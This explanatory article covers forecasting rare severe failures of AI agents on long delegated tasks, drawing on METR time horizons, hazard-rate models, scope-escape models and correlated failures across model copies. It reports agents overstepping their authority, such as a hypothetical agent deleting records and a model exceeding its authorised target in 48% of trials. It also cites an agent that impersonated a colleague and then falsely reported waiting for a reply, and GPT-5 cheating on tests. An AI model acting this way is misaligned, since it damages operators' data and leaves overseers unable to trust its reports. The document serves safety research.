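# Forecasting rare severe failures when AI systems take on longer delegated tasks

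## What exactly is being forecast?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run programs, change files and send messages. Companies now give agents whole assignments and look at the result afterwards. Forecasting rare severe failures means estimating, before an agent starts, how likely it is to do serious damage during the assignment, including damage that no test has yet produced.

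A *delegated task* is an assignment that an AI agent carries out through its own actions, without a person approving each one. Suppose a company wants its customer database moved to a new system overnight. An engineer gives an agent access to both systems, describes the job and goes home. By morning the agent has taken about 2,000 actions to read table definitions, copy records, run checks, fix the problems it found and switch the website to the new system.

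The migration can go wrong in different ways. The agent may get stuck on a malformed date field and stop, leaving the old database untouched. It has then failed the task, and the company has lost a night. Or the agent may get the new system working perfectly, but switch off a backup job along the way because it kept locking one of the tables. Anyone who checked only the result would call this migration a success, yet the agent had no authority to touch the backup job. Switching it off was a *harmful action*, meaning one that damages someone or exceeds what the agent was authorised to do. In a worse case, the agent runs short of disk space and deletes what looks like an old copy but is the only complete record of last year's orders. That is a *severe failure*, a harmful action whose damage is large or cannot be undone.

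Turning off a backup job is a minor harm if an engineer can switch it back on in the morning, while deleting orders that nobody can recover is a severe one. But it is hard to tell minor harms from severe ones by looking at the action alone. If an agent deletes the orders an hour after turning off the backup, turning off the backup helped make the loss permanent. A claim that an agent "fails 5% of the time" could refer to any of these events, so it is of little use unless it specifies which one.

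### Per action, per task, per deployment

A forecast also needs a unit, such as an action, a task or a deployment. If the failure is permanent data loss, the probability per action is the chance that the agent's next action causes it. The probability per task is the chance that it happens at some point during the night, and the probability per deployment is the chance that it happens to any customer of the agent's vendor within a year. These probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude, although they concern the same event.

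Some invented figures for the migration show how far correct forecasts for the same agent can differ, depending on whether they cover one action, one migration or a year of migrations. Suppose every action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a severe failure. A reviewer who studies single actions would find them 99.9999% safe. Over a migration of 2,000 actions, the chance of a severe failure is about 0.2%, or one night in 500, which an engineer with one database to move might well accept. If the vendor's customers run 1,000 such migrations in a year, the vendor should expect about two severe failures, and the chance of at least one is about 86%.

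The chance per action can change during the night, so statisticians use a *hazard rate*, which is the chance that an event happens in the next action or hour if it has not happened yet. If 10,000 migrations are still intact at 2 a.m. and two of them fail severely before 3 a.m., the hazard rate for that hour is 0.02%. *Cumulative risk* is the chance that the event happens at least once over a whole task or deployment. Ten hours at 0.02% each give the 0.2% per night used above.

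*Expected harm* accounts for how bad the damage is, which probabilities alone do not. It is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its damage. Suppose one migration in twenty causes a nuisance that costs $1,000 to fix, and one in 500 loses records worth $5 million. The nuisances add $50 to the expected harm of a migration, and the lost records add $10,000. The *tail* is the rare extreme part of a distribution, here the costliest outcomes (elsewhere it can mean the riskiest inputs). In this example, the tail is 0.2% of migrations but accounts for more than 99% of the expected harm. An engineer who watched thirty migrations would most likely see only a nuisance or two, and would estimate the expected harm about 200 times too low.

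### How long the tasks have become

*Task length* can mean the number of actions an agent takes or the time a skilled person would need for the same job. Estimating risk per action requires the first measure. Most published figures use the second, largely because of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the 50% *time horizon*, which is the task length, measured in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time.

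METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and records how long they take. It gives the AI agent six independent attempts at each task. It then fits a logistic curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

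A five-hour horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, in large part because they take fewer actions. An agent's chance of success on a particular five-hour task can also be far from 50%. When METR looked at GPT-5, an OpenAI model, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could split them up and work in parallel. In the terms above, a thousand small jobs belong to the deployment.

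In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The last row below gives METR's figure for a model that Anthropic released in February, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
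| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | about 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | about 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so its later chart may not match the January rows exactly. The width of the intervals matters more. For Opus 4.6, the upper bound is thirteen times the lower, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little basis for setting an upper bound. When METR added a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. METR also has few human timings for the longest tasks. The January suite had 31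 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

The horizon's growth rate depends on the start date chosen for the series. In the January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. With the previous version of the suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, so the choice of tasks alone may shift the trend noticeably.

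METR has since tried to extend the range of tasks it can measure. In November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new plot includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities still grew exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

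Horizons look shorter on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents independently completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses this and similar data from Google to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do. After adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments, he estimates that the real horizon at 80% success is about nine minutes for Google's agents and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers start each task with little context, and a specialist may need as little as a tenth of their time. Even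 a tenfold correction leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

The lower numbers are less reassuring for a forecast of harm than they seem, because OpenAI's researchers evidently give agents four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents fail about two times in three. A failing agent keeps acting until something stops it.

### How long agents run unattended

The best public source on how long agents actually run is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions. Part of it measures the length of turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The end of a turn is at least a potential *review point*, a moment when a person or a separate system checks the agent's work and can stop it.

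The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and that barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Single runs can last far longer. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez recalls Anthropic's claim from late 2025 that Claude had worked on a workplace chat application for more than 30 hours with nobody stepping in.

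The turn figures are from early 2026 and cover interactive sessions of one product, with a user more or less available. They probably would not cover the overnight migration. When customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, the company cannot tell how long those agents run, because it sees individual requests and has no reliable way to link them into sessions.

Anthropic's usage data gives an estimate of how closely people supervise agents. New Claude Code users let the agent proceed without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in. That is plausible for software, where a user can run the code and see whether it works. Among customers'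 own agents, supervision decreased as tasks became more complex. People had some involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) on the simplest tasks and in 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic also estimates that only 0.8% of these tool calls were irreversible, and gives sending an email to a customer as an example. How much this figure matters also depends on the unit. At that average rate, a migration of 2,000 actions would include 16 irreversible ones, most of them presumably harmless. The totals are larger still across a whole deployment. In a later study of about 235,000 people, Anthropic put the average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. If that average held for everyone in the study, their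 combined use would be 4.7 million hours a week, and an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per hour would happen to one of them almost every working day.

### Success and safety are separate measurements

A time horizon measures an agent's success at tasks but not its safety. METR runs its tests in a setting where nothing real is at stake, and most of its tasks have clear criteria that a program can score. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the benchmark, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, in which METR admits that very few of its tasks are "punishing", meaning that a single mistake seldom does much harm. METR does search the runs for reward hacking, where a model earns its score by exploiting the test, and it re-scores the runs in question. This keeps cheating out of the success rate, but it doesn't penalize an agent for switching off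 a backup job on its way to a correct result.

The method would also struggle to measure probabilities as low as those that matter here. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If a 1% rate of ordinary failure is that hard to estimate, a severe failure rate of one night in 500 is far too low for this method to measure.

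To know whether an agent stays within its authority, developers have to test for that directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, describes an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its intended scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. The more capable model overstepped less, at least on this test, so capability and harmful action need not rise together. But OpenAI built the test itself, around one kind of temptation, and a result of 0% is a *clean record*, a series of tests in which the failure of interest never occurred. Its value as evidence depends heavily on how many cases there were and how closely they resemble the work people will delegate.

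The time horizon still affects the forecast because people tend to give longer assignments to agents that can finish them, which increases exposure to failure. If the typical assignment grows from 200 actions to 2,000, the risk per action has to fall tenfold to keep the risk per task the same.

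## How does a small chance of harm per action add up?

Take the overnight migration again, with a one-in-a-million chance of severe failure per action. The easiest way to the risk of a whole run is to start from the chance that nothing goes wrong. If p is the chance of failure per action, the agent gets through one action safely with probability 1 − p, through two with probability (1 − p)², and through n with probability (1 − p)^n, provided p stays the same throughout. The cumulative risk is the remainder:

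cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For short runs, multiplying n by p gives almost the same answer. The table compares the two for p = 1 in a million.

| Actions (n) | Shortcut (np) | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.995% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 693,000 | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 300% | 95% |

The shortcut np overstates the risk because it counts a run that would have failed twice as two failures. The overstatement is roughly np/2 as a proportion of the risk, or 5% when np is 0.1. When np is 1, the shortcut gives a risk of 100%, but the true risk is about 63%. On long runs, np is still useful as the expected number of failures if the agent could carry on after each one. It is also an upper limit on the risk, even when one action affects the next, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed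 the sum of their chances.

People often apply the same arithmetic to ordinary mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than an even chance of getting 69 steps right in a row. They treat this only as a baseline, since an agent can notice a mistake and still finish the job. That ability to recover matters less for severe failures, because deleted orders, for example, stay deleted however well the agent works afterwards.

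Wang and colleagues also give a more general formula, in which the chance of getting through a run is the product of (1 − hazard rate) over all its steps. It doesn't require the actions to be independent, because each step's hazard rate already includes the effects of earlier steps. The simple formula adds the assumption that the hazard rate is constant, and there is evidence against that for ordinary errors. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) derives a bound without that assumption. If the hazard rate never falls below some value, the cumulative risk is at least what the simple formula gives for that value. Likewise, if the rate never rises above some value, the risk is at most what the formula gives for that value. For example, if the hazard rate stays between one in ten million and one in a million per action, the risk over a 100,000-action run is between about 1% and 9.5%.

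### Which actions to count

The *GHOST* paper counts opportunities to break a safety rule rather than all actions. An example from Wang and colleagues shows how few of an agent's actions may matter. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 22 minutes, and only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misaddressed message, changed anything outside the agent.

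Suppose the risk in the migration comes entirely from its 16 or so irreversible actions. A one-in-8,000 chance of disaster at each gives the same 0.2% risk for the night, but it changes the forecast for longer jobs. A migration that takes twice as many actions because the agent reads more documentation would be no riskier, while one with twice as many deletions would be about twice as risky.

Counting only the dangerous-looking actions can miss harm because, as the *GHOST* paper also points out, a series of permitted actions can lead to an unacceptable result. For example, an agent may have permission to copy customer records into a shared folder and to open that folder to a contractor. If it does both, it leaks the records to the contractor.

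### What longer tasks demand

METR's original plot showed task length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that rate, tasks become eight times longer each year. If the migration grew at that pace while the hazard stayed at one in a million per action, its 2,000 actions would become 16,000 after a year, with a cumulative risk of 1.6%. The risk would be 12% after two years and 64% after three, when the migration would take just over a million actions. To keep the risk per task at 0.2%, the hazard per action would have to fall eightfold every year, to about one in 512 million by the end of the third.

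The required improvement depends heavily on the growth rate. Given METR's January 2026 doubling times, the hazard would have to fall each year by a factor of about 3.6 on the trend since 2019, 7 on the trend since 2023, and 17 on the trend since 2024.

These figures probably overstate what longer tasks alone require, since improved agents may need fewer actions for the same job. The tasks people actually delegate may also lengthen more slowly than the benchmark trend. Naam finds that between June and October 2026 the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

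Exposure also grows when people delegate more tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports an OpenAI estimate that its researchers' median daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October, and from $11,000 to $23,000 at the 90th percentile. Spending only loosely tracks the number of actions, because prices and model choice also change. If a vendor's customers run twice as many tasks and each is eight times as long, the hazard rate must fall sixteenfold to keep the expected number of severe failures constant.

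Longer tasks carry more risk, but they also get more done. At the same hazard rate, one eight-hour job carries the same risk as eight one-hour jobs, so the risk per unit of work doesn't change. But splitting the work into eight jobs gives someone seven extra chances to notice a problem, such as a backup being off. People who can delegate longer jobs are also likely to delegate more work in total, which adds to the overall risk.

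### Runs that finish, stop or get out of bounds

The compounding formula takes the number of actions as given. In practice an agent may finish early or give up, and either ending removes the chance of later harm. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models these endings together. Each run is a series of attempts, and each attempt has one of four results:

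- the agent completes the task within its authority;
- it stops safely, by declaring the task impossible or handing it to a person;
- it has an effect outside what the operator allowed, which Bouke calls a scope escape;
- none of these happens, and the run continues.

If the agent tries something out of bounds and the environment blocks it, the run continues. A scope escape counts as a harmful action here, even if it isn't severe.

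Let s, g and e be the chances of completion, safe stopping and escape on the next attempt, given that the run is still going, and let h be their sum. (If a monitor can shut the run down, the chance of that goes into h as well.) For the agent to escape on attempt t, the run has to last through the t − 1 attempts before it, which has probability (1 − h)^(t − 1), and then end in an escape, which has probability e. Adding this up over all attempts until the agent reaches its limit of K gives a geometric series, with the sum:

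chance of escape within K attempts = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the run has ended by then, for any reason. The fraction e/h is the share of endings that are escapes.

Bouke works through two cases with ten attempts and no safe stopping. When completion and escape each have a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of an escape is 9.15%, which the paper prints as 0.092. When each has a 10% chance, it is 44.6%. Escape is exactly as likely as completion in both cases, so an evaluation that reported only the ratio of escapes to completions would not show this difference. With unlimited attempts, the chance of an escape would reach 50% in either case, but after ten attempts, 82% of runs in the first case have neither completed nor escaped, compared with 11% in the second.

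The compounding formula ignores the possibility that an agent finishes its task, and would give 9.6% for the slow case and 65% for the fast one. It therefore works well when a run is unlikely to end for any reason other than harm, but poorly when many agents finish before they have had time to do harm.

With no limit on attempts, the chance of escape is e/h. Since 1/h is the average number of attempts in a run, this is the chance of escape per attempt multiplied by the average length of a run. The same formula gives the risk of severe failure in the migration. If the agent has a one-in-2,000 chance of finishing at each action, the average run is about 2,000 actions long and the risk is 0.2%, as before. Now suppose the engineer forgot to give the agent a password required to finish the job. The risk per action stays the same, but if the agent has a one-in-20,000 chance of giving up at each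 action, the average run becomes ten times as long and the risk for the whole run rises to nearly 2%. If the agent never gives up and nothing else stops it, a severe failure is certain eventually.

A forecast should therefore account for how readily an agent stops as well as how likely it is to do harm. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of coding tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time without the option to flag the problem for a person, and 9% of the time with it. The drop may reflect more safe stopping, but Bouke cautions that the option may also have changed how often the model tried to cheat.

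### Setting a limit on attempts

The same formula gives the largest number of attempts that keeps the chance of escape within a tolerance ε:

largest K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

A tolerance of 5% allows five attempts in Bouke's slow case but none in the fast case, where the first attempt alone carries a 10% risk. For the migration with the missing password, a tolerance of 0.5% allows about 5,770 actions. The migration with the password needs no limit at that tolerance, because its risk would not exceed 0.2% however long it ran.

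A limit of this kind relies on the assumption that the hazards are constant and don't depend on the limit itself. An agent told it has three attempts left may behave differently from one told it has three hundred, so hazards measured in a test with one limit may not apply to a deployment with another. Allowing more attempts can never reduce the chance of an escape, though.

### The agent's attempts and the environment's defences

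Bouke also splits the escape hazard into two factors, e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds on its next attempt and b is the chance that the environment lets it through. Halving either factor halves the hazard. Training and instructions mainly lower a, while permissions and isolation mainly lower b.

Two studies that Bouke cites show why the factors need separate measurements. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In the other, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. The second model tried at least as often, but its environment stopped far more of its attempts. Anyone who counted only successful escapes would think the second model was much safer, but it could succeed more often than they expected on a system with looser permissions. The figures are rates per run, so they only approximate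 a and b, which are defined per attempt.

The two factors can't be fully separated, because the environment affects a as well as b. An agent that is blocked may give up or may look for another way. There is also very little data for the model. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that at most 11 recorded blocked attempts well enough to estimate the two factors, and that none reported everything the full model needs. For now, the model is mostly useful for showing which measurements are missing.

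### Ten thousand copies

A vendor has to add up the risk over all its customers. Suppose its customers run 10,000 tasks, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of severe failure. If the tasks fail independently, the same compounding formula used for actions gives a 63% chance of at least one severe failure.

Now suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the model has a particular flaw. For example, it might mistake records from the hour that repeats when the clocks go back for duplicates, and delete them. The model fails one task in ten if it has the flaw, and none otherwise. The chance of failure on any one task is still one in 10,000, and the expected number of failures over 10,000 tasks is still one.

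| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | about 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| Average number of failures, if there are any | 1.6 | about 1,000 |

A vendor with independent failures will probably see at least one, and can pay for the damage and learn from it. A vendor with the shared risk has a 99.9% chance of seeing none, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the flaw is absent. If the number of tasks grows tenfold, the vendor with independent failures should expect about ten. The vendor with the shared risk still has a 0.1% chance of any failures, but would then have about 10,000 of them.

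Bouke gives the limits that apply when nobody knows how the failures are related. If N agents each have a chance F of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is between F and N × F (or 100%, if that is smaller). For the vendor's tasks, the range is 0.01% to 100%, so knowing only the risk per task barely narrows down the chance of at least one failure.

The expected harm is the same in the two cases only if a thousand losses do a thousand times the damage of one. They may well do more, because a vendor's engineers can spend a day helping one customer rebuild its order history but can't do that for a thousand customers at once. If the 10,000 tasks ran one after another, the vendor could halt them after the first few losses. The flaw does its full damage when the tasks run at the same time or when nobody discovers the losses until later.

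A shared risk can come from uncertainty about the failure rate, even without a specific bug. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of failure per task is equally likely to be zero or two in 10,000. The average is one in 10,000, but the chance of at least one failure among the 10,000 tasks is 43%, because there is a 50% chance that the rate is zero. Uncertainty about a rate that all the copies share always makes both a deployment with no failures and one with many failures more likely than they would be if tasks failed independently at the average rate.

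### Do copies fail independently?

Agents built on the same model can fail together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that a small number of similar models will power many of the world's agents, because few organisations can afford to train one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single malicious prompt or unusual situation could make all the agents that share a model fail at once.

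In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report the most direct test of whether two agents fail independently. They gave pairs of agents 6,000 small retail and financial assignments, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and scored the results with ordinary code. When both agents ran on the same small model, one failed 39.4% of the assignments and the other 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of assignments, but both failed on 36.3%. When at least one agent failed, both failed nine times out of ten.

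In this design the first agent passed its work to the second, so a bad handoff could explain some of the overlap. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same effect in smaller experiments where the agents worked in parallel and never saw each other's output.

The failures in the main test were common and mostly harmless. When failures are rare, assuming independence can be wrong by a much larger factor. In a secondary run that put a stronger model, Grok 4.5, in the first position, the first agent failed on only 33 of 1,901 assignments, and the second agent failed on all 33. Independence would have predicted about two joint failures. This run was also a handoff, so it may overstate how much the agents had in common. The arithmetic is still worrying for anyone who relies on a second copy to check the first. If each copy misses a dangerous action once in 10,000 times, both would miss it once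 in 100 million times if they were independent, but once in 10,000 if they had identical blind spots.

These results concern two agents working on the same assignment, where both may fail because the assignment is hard. The vendor's agents work on different customers' databases. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that whether an agent failed on one assignment barely helped to predict whether it would fail on the next, different one, with correlations no higher than about 0.055. This gives some support for treating ordinary failures on varied work as independent. It can't settle whether agents share a flaw, because a flaw in the model would be present in every assignment, and even six thousand assignments on one model are a sample of only one model.

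Using several models helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the second agent with a model from another company, the overlap in failures fell from 90% to 79%. Whether two different models came from the same company made no consistent difference. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an older software experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written programs for the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since repeated the experiment with 48 programs that coding agents wrote using 23 models, and again found many failures in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models from different providers also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would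 explain.

Failures may be more correlated among more capable models. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies had more strongly correlated failures than two weaker models from the same company. When the agents received adversarial information, their participation caused pricing errors five to seven times as large as those caused by random noise. The experiments did not test how these effects change as the number of agents grows, and markets may be a special case because traders all react to the same news.

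Copies of a model can also fail together because of something outside the model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) lists corrupted search indexes, shared monitoring data and common tools among the possible causes. If a thousand migration agents check with the same backup service before deleting a copy of some data, and the service wrongly reports that deletion is safe, running the agents on different models would make little difference.

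## Does the chance of failing stay the same through a task?

Most of the calculations so far use the same risk for an agent's two-thousandth action as for its first. Nobody has measured whether the risk of severe failure stays constant in this way. Researchers have studied task failure, which is much more common, but their interpretation of it has changed twice since 2025.

### A half-life for agents

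Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human task time, which is the time a skilled person would need to do the same work.

He treats a task as a chain of subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, so its chance of completing the task is the product of its chances on the parts. It also shouldn't matter how anyone cuts the task up. An hour of work should be equally risky as one 60-minute task or as six ten-minute ones. If S(t) is the chance of succeeding at a task of t minutes, S(t + u) must then equal S(t) × S(u), and the only declining curve with that property is exponential:

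S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

Here λ is the hazard rate per minute, and h, which equals ln 2 / λ, is METR's 50% time horizon. The horizon works like a half-life, so an agent succeeds at 50% of tasks as long as its horizon, 25% of tasks twice as long and about 6% of tasks four times as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a horizon of 59 minutes, which implies a hazard rate of about 1.2% per minute. With a constant hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next minute would still be about 1.2% however much of the task it had already got right.

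The model also predicts horizons for higher success rates. The 80% horizon should be about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes (METR measured 15) and a 99% horizon of less than a minute.

Ord judged that the exponential curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own log-logistic curve, which has an extra parameter, but he didn't test this formally. He also noticed that people don't follow the exponential curve. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, only 0.4% of attempts should succeed at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, the figure for six hours.) One explanation he suggested is that people are better at correcting their earlier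 mistakes.

### Hamilton's reanalysis

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines last. It adds a shape parameter, k, to the exponential curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard rate is then proportional to t^(k − 1). If k is 1, the hazard stays constant and the curve is Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls with time, as it does for newborn babies. With a k of 0.6, for example, the hazard drops by about 24% each time the elapsed time doubles.

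Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what different values of k imply for an agent with a five-hour horizon.

| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 30-minute tasks | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Success on 5-hour tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 10-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 41% |
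| Success on 20-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 99% horizon | 4.3 minutes | 16 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

A lower k makes success look more likely on very long tasks and less likely on short ones. The last row also shows how much a small change in shape can move an estimate in the tail. The 1% failure rate for people on tasks lasting a fifth of a second comes from extending the curve that far, and no one has observed it.

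Ord explained his change of mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published on 4 February 2026, where he wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter can always fit at least as well. By his reading, the models' values of k, which sets the curve's shape, cluster around 0.6 and have barely changed over the years. Newer models have longer horizons because their hazard is lower throughout the task.

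Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but an average 80% horizon, which is the pattern that a lower k, closer to the human value, would produce. Ord was puzzled that its estimated k was instead close to those of other models. He suspects that there is too little data on any one model.

### Why the 99% horizon is unknown

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic one. The Weibull fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for another seven, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. The two curves nearly coincide at success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the useful data lies.

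The Weibull and log-logistic curves diverge where failures are rare. According to Ord, the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic, so two analysts with the same data could tell an engineer that an agent is 99% reliable on ten-minute tasks or only on 30-second tasks. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart where failures are as rare as one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of one another, whereas METR's January suite had 228.

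Even the 80% horizon is disputed. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, points out that tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Allowing for this, Moss estimated a recent model's 80% horizon at about five minutes, compared with METR's 42. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own statistical model, which also allows for varying difficulty, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suggested that Moss had included too much noise from tasks whose human times METR had only estimated.

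None of these curves can safely be applied to other kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an agent acts on what it sees on the screen, than for software tasks.

### Easy tasks outlast hard ones

The measured hazard can fall during a task even if no agent becomes more dependable as it works. A falling hazard therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent that has worked for five hours without failing has become safer to trust with a longer assignment.

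Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant on every task, at 7% per hour on the easy ones and 50% on the hard ones. Across all tasks, 28% of runs fail in the first hour. Most of these failures are on hard tasks, so easy tasks make up a growing share of the remaining runs, and the pooled hazard falls to about 7% by the eighth hour.

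The pooled figure is still useful to a forecaster who knows only that a run has lasted seven hours. It would mislead an engineer who knows that her migration is hard, because the migration's hazard is 50% in the eighth hour, the same as in the first. It would also mislead anyone whose mix of tasks differed from the mix in the data.

Ord warned of this in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that if tasks vary enough in difficulty, a pooled curve with a k of 0.6 can come from tasks whose true k is 0.6 or any higher value, including values above 1. Hamilton's estimates therefore rule out a hazard that falls very steeply within tasks, but not one that stays constant or rises. When Zhao simulated tasks of mixed difficulty, each with a constant hazard, the fitted k was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's range for the leading models.

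### What repeated runs add

Zhao separates the two explanations by using METR's repeated runs of agents on each task. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two one-hour runs both succeed should equal the chance of success on a two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, the second hour of a long run is safer than the first hour of a new one, so a single task has to be longer than two hours to have the same chance of success as the two runs. If the hazard rises, that task is shorter than two hours. In the Weibull model, its length is 2^(1/k) times that of a one-hour task, which gives four hours when k is 0.5 and about 1.4 hours when k is 2.

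Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which estimates the task length at which four runs in a row all succeed half the time. That length is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, while a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the 2.4 figure corresponds to a k of about 1.6, meaning that the hazard rises during the task.

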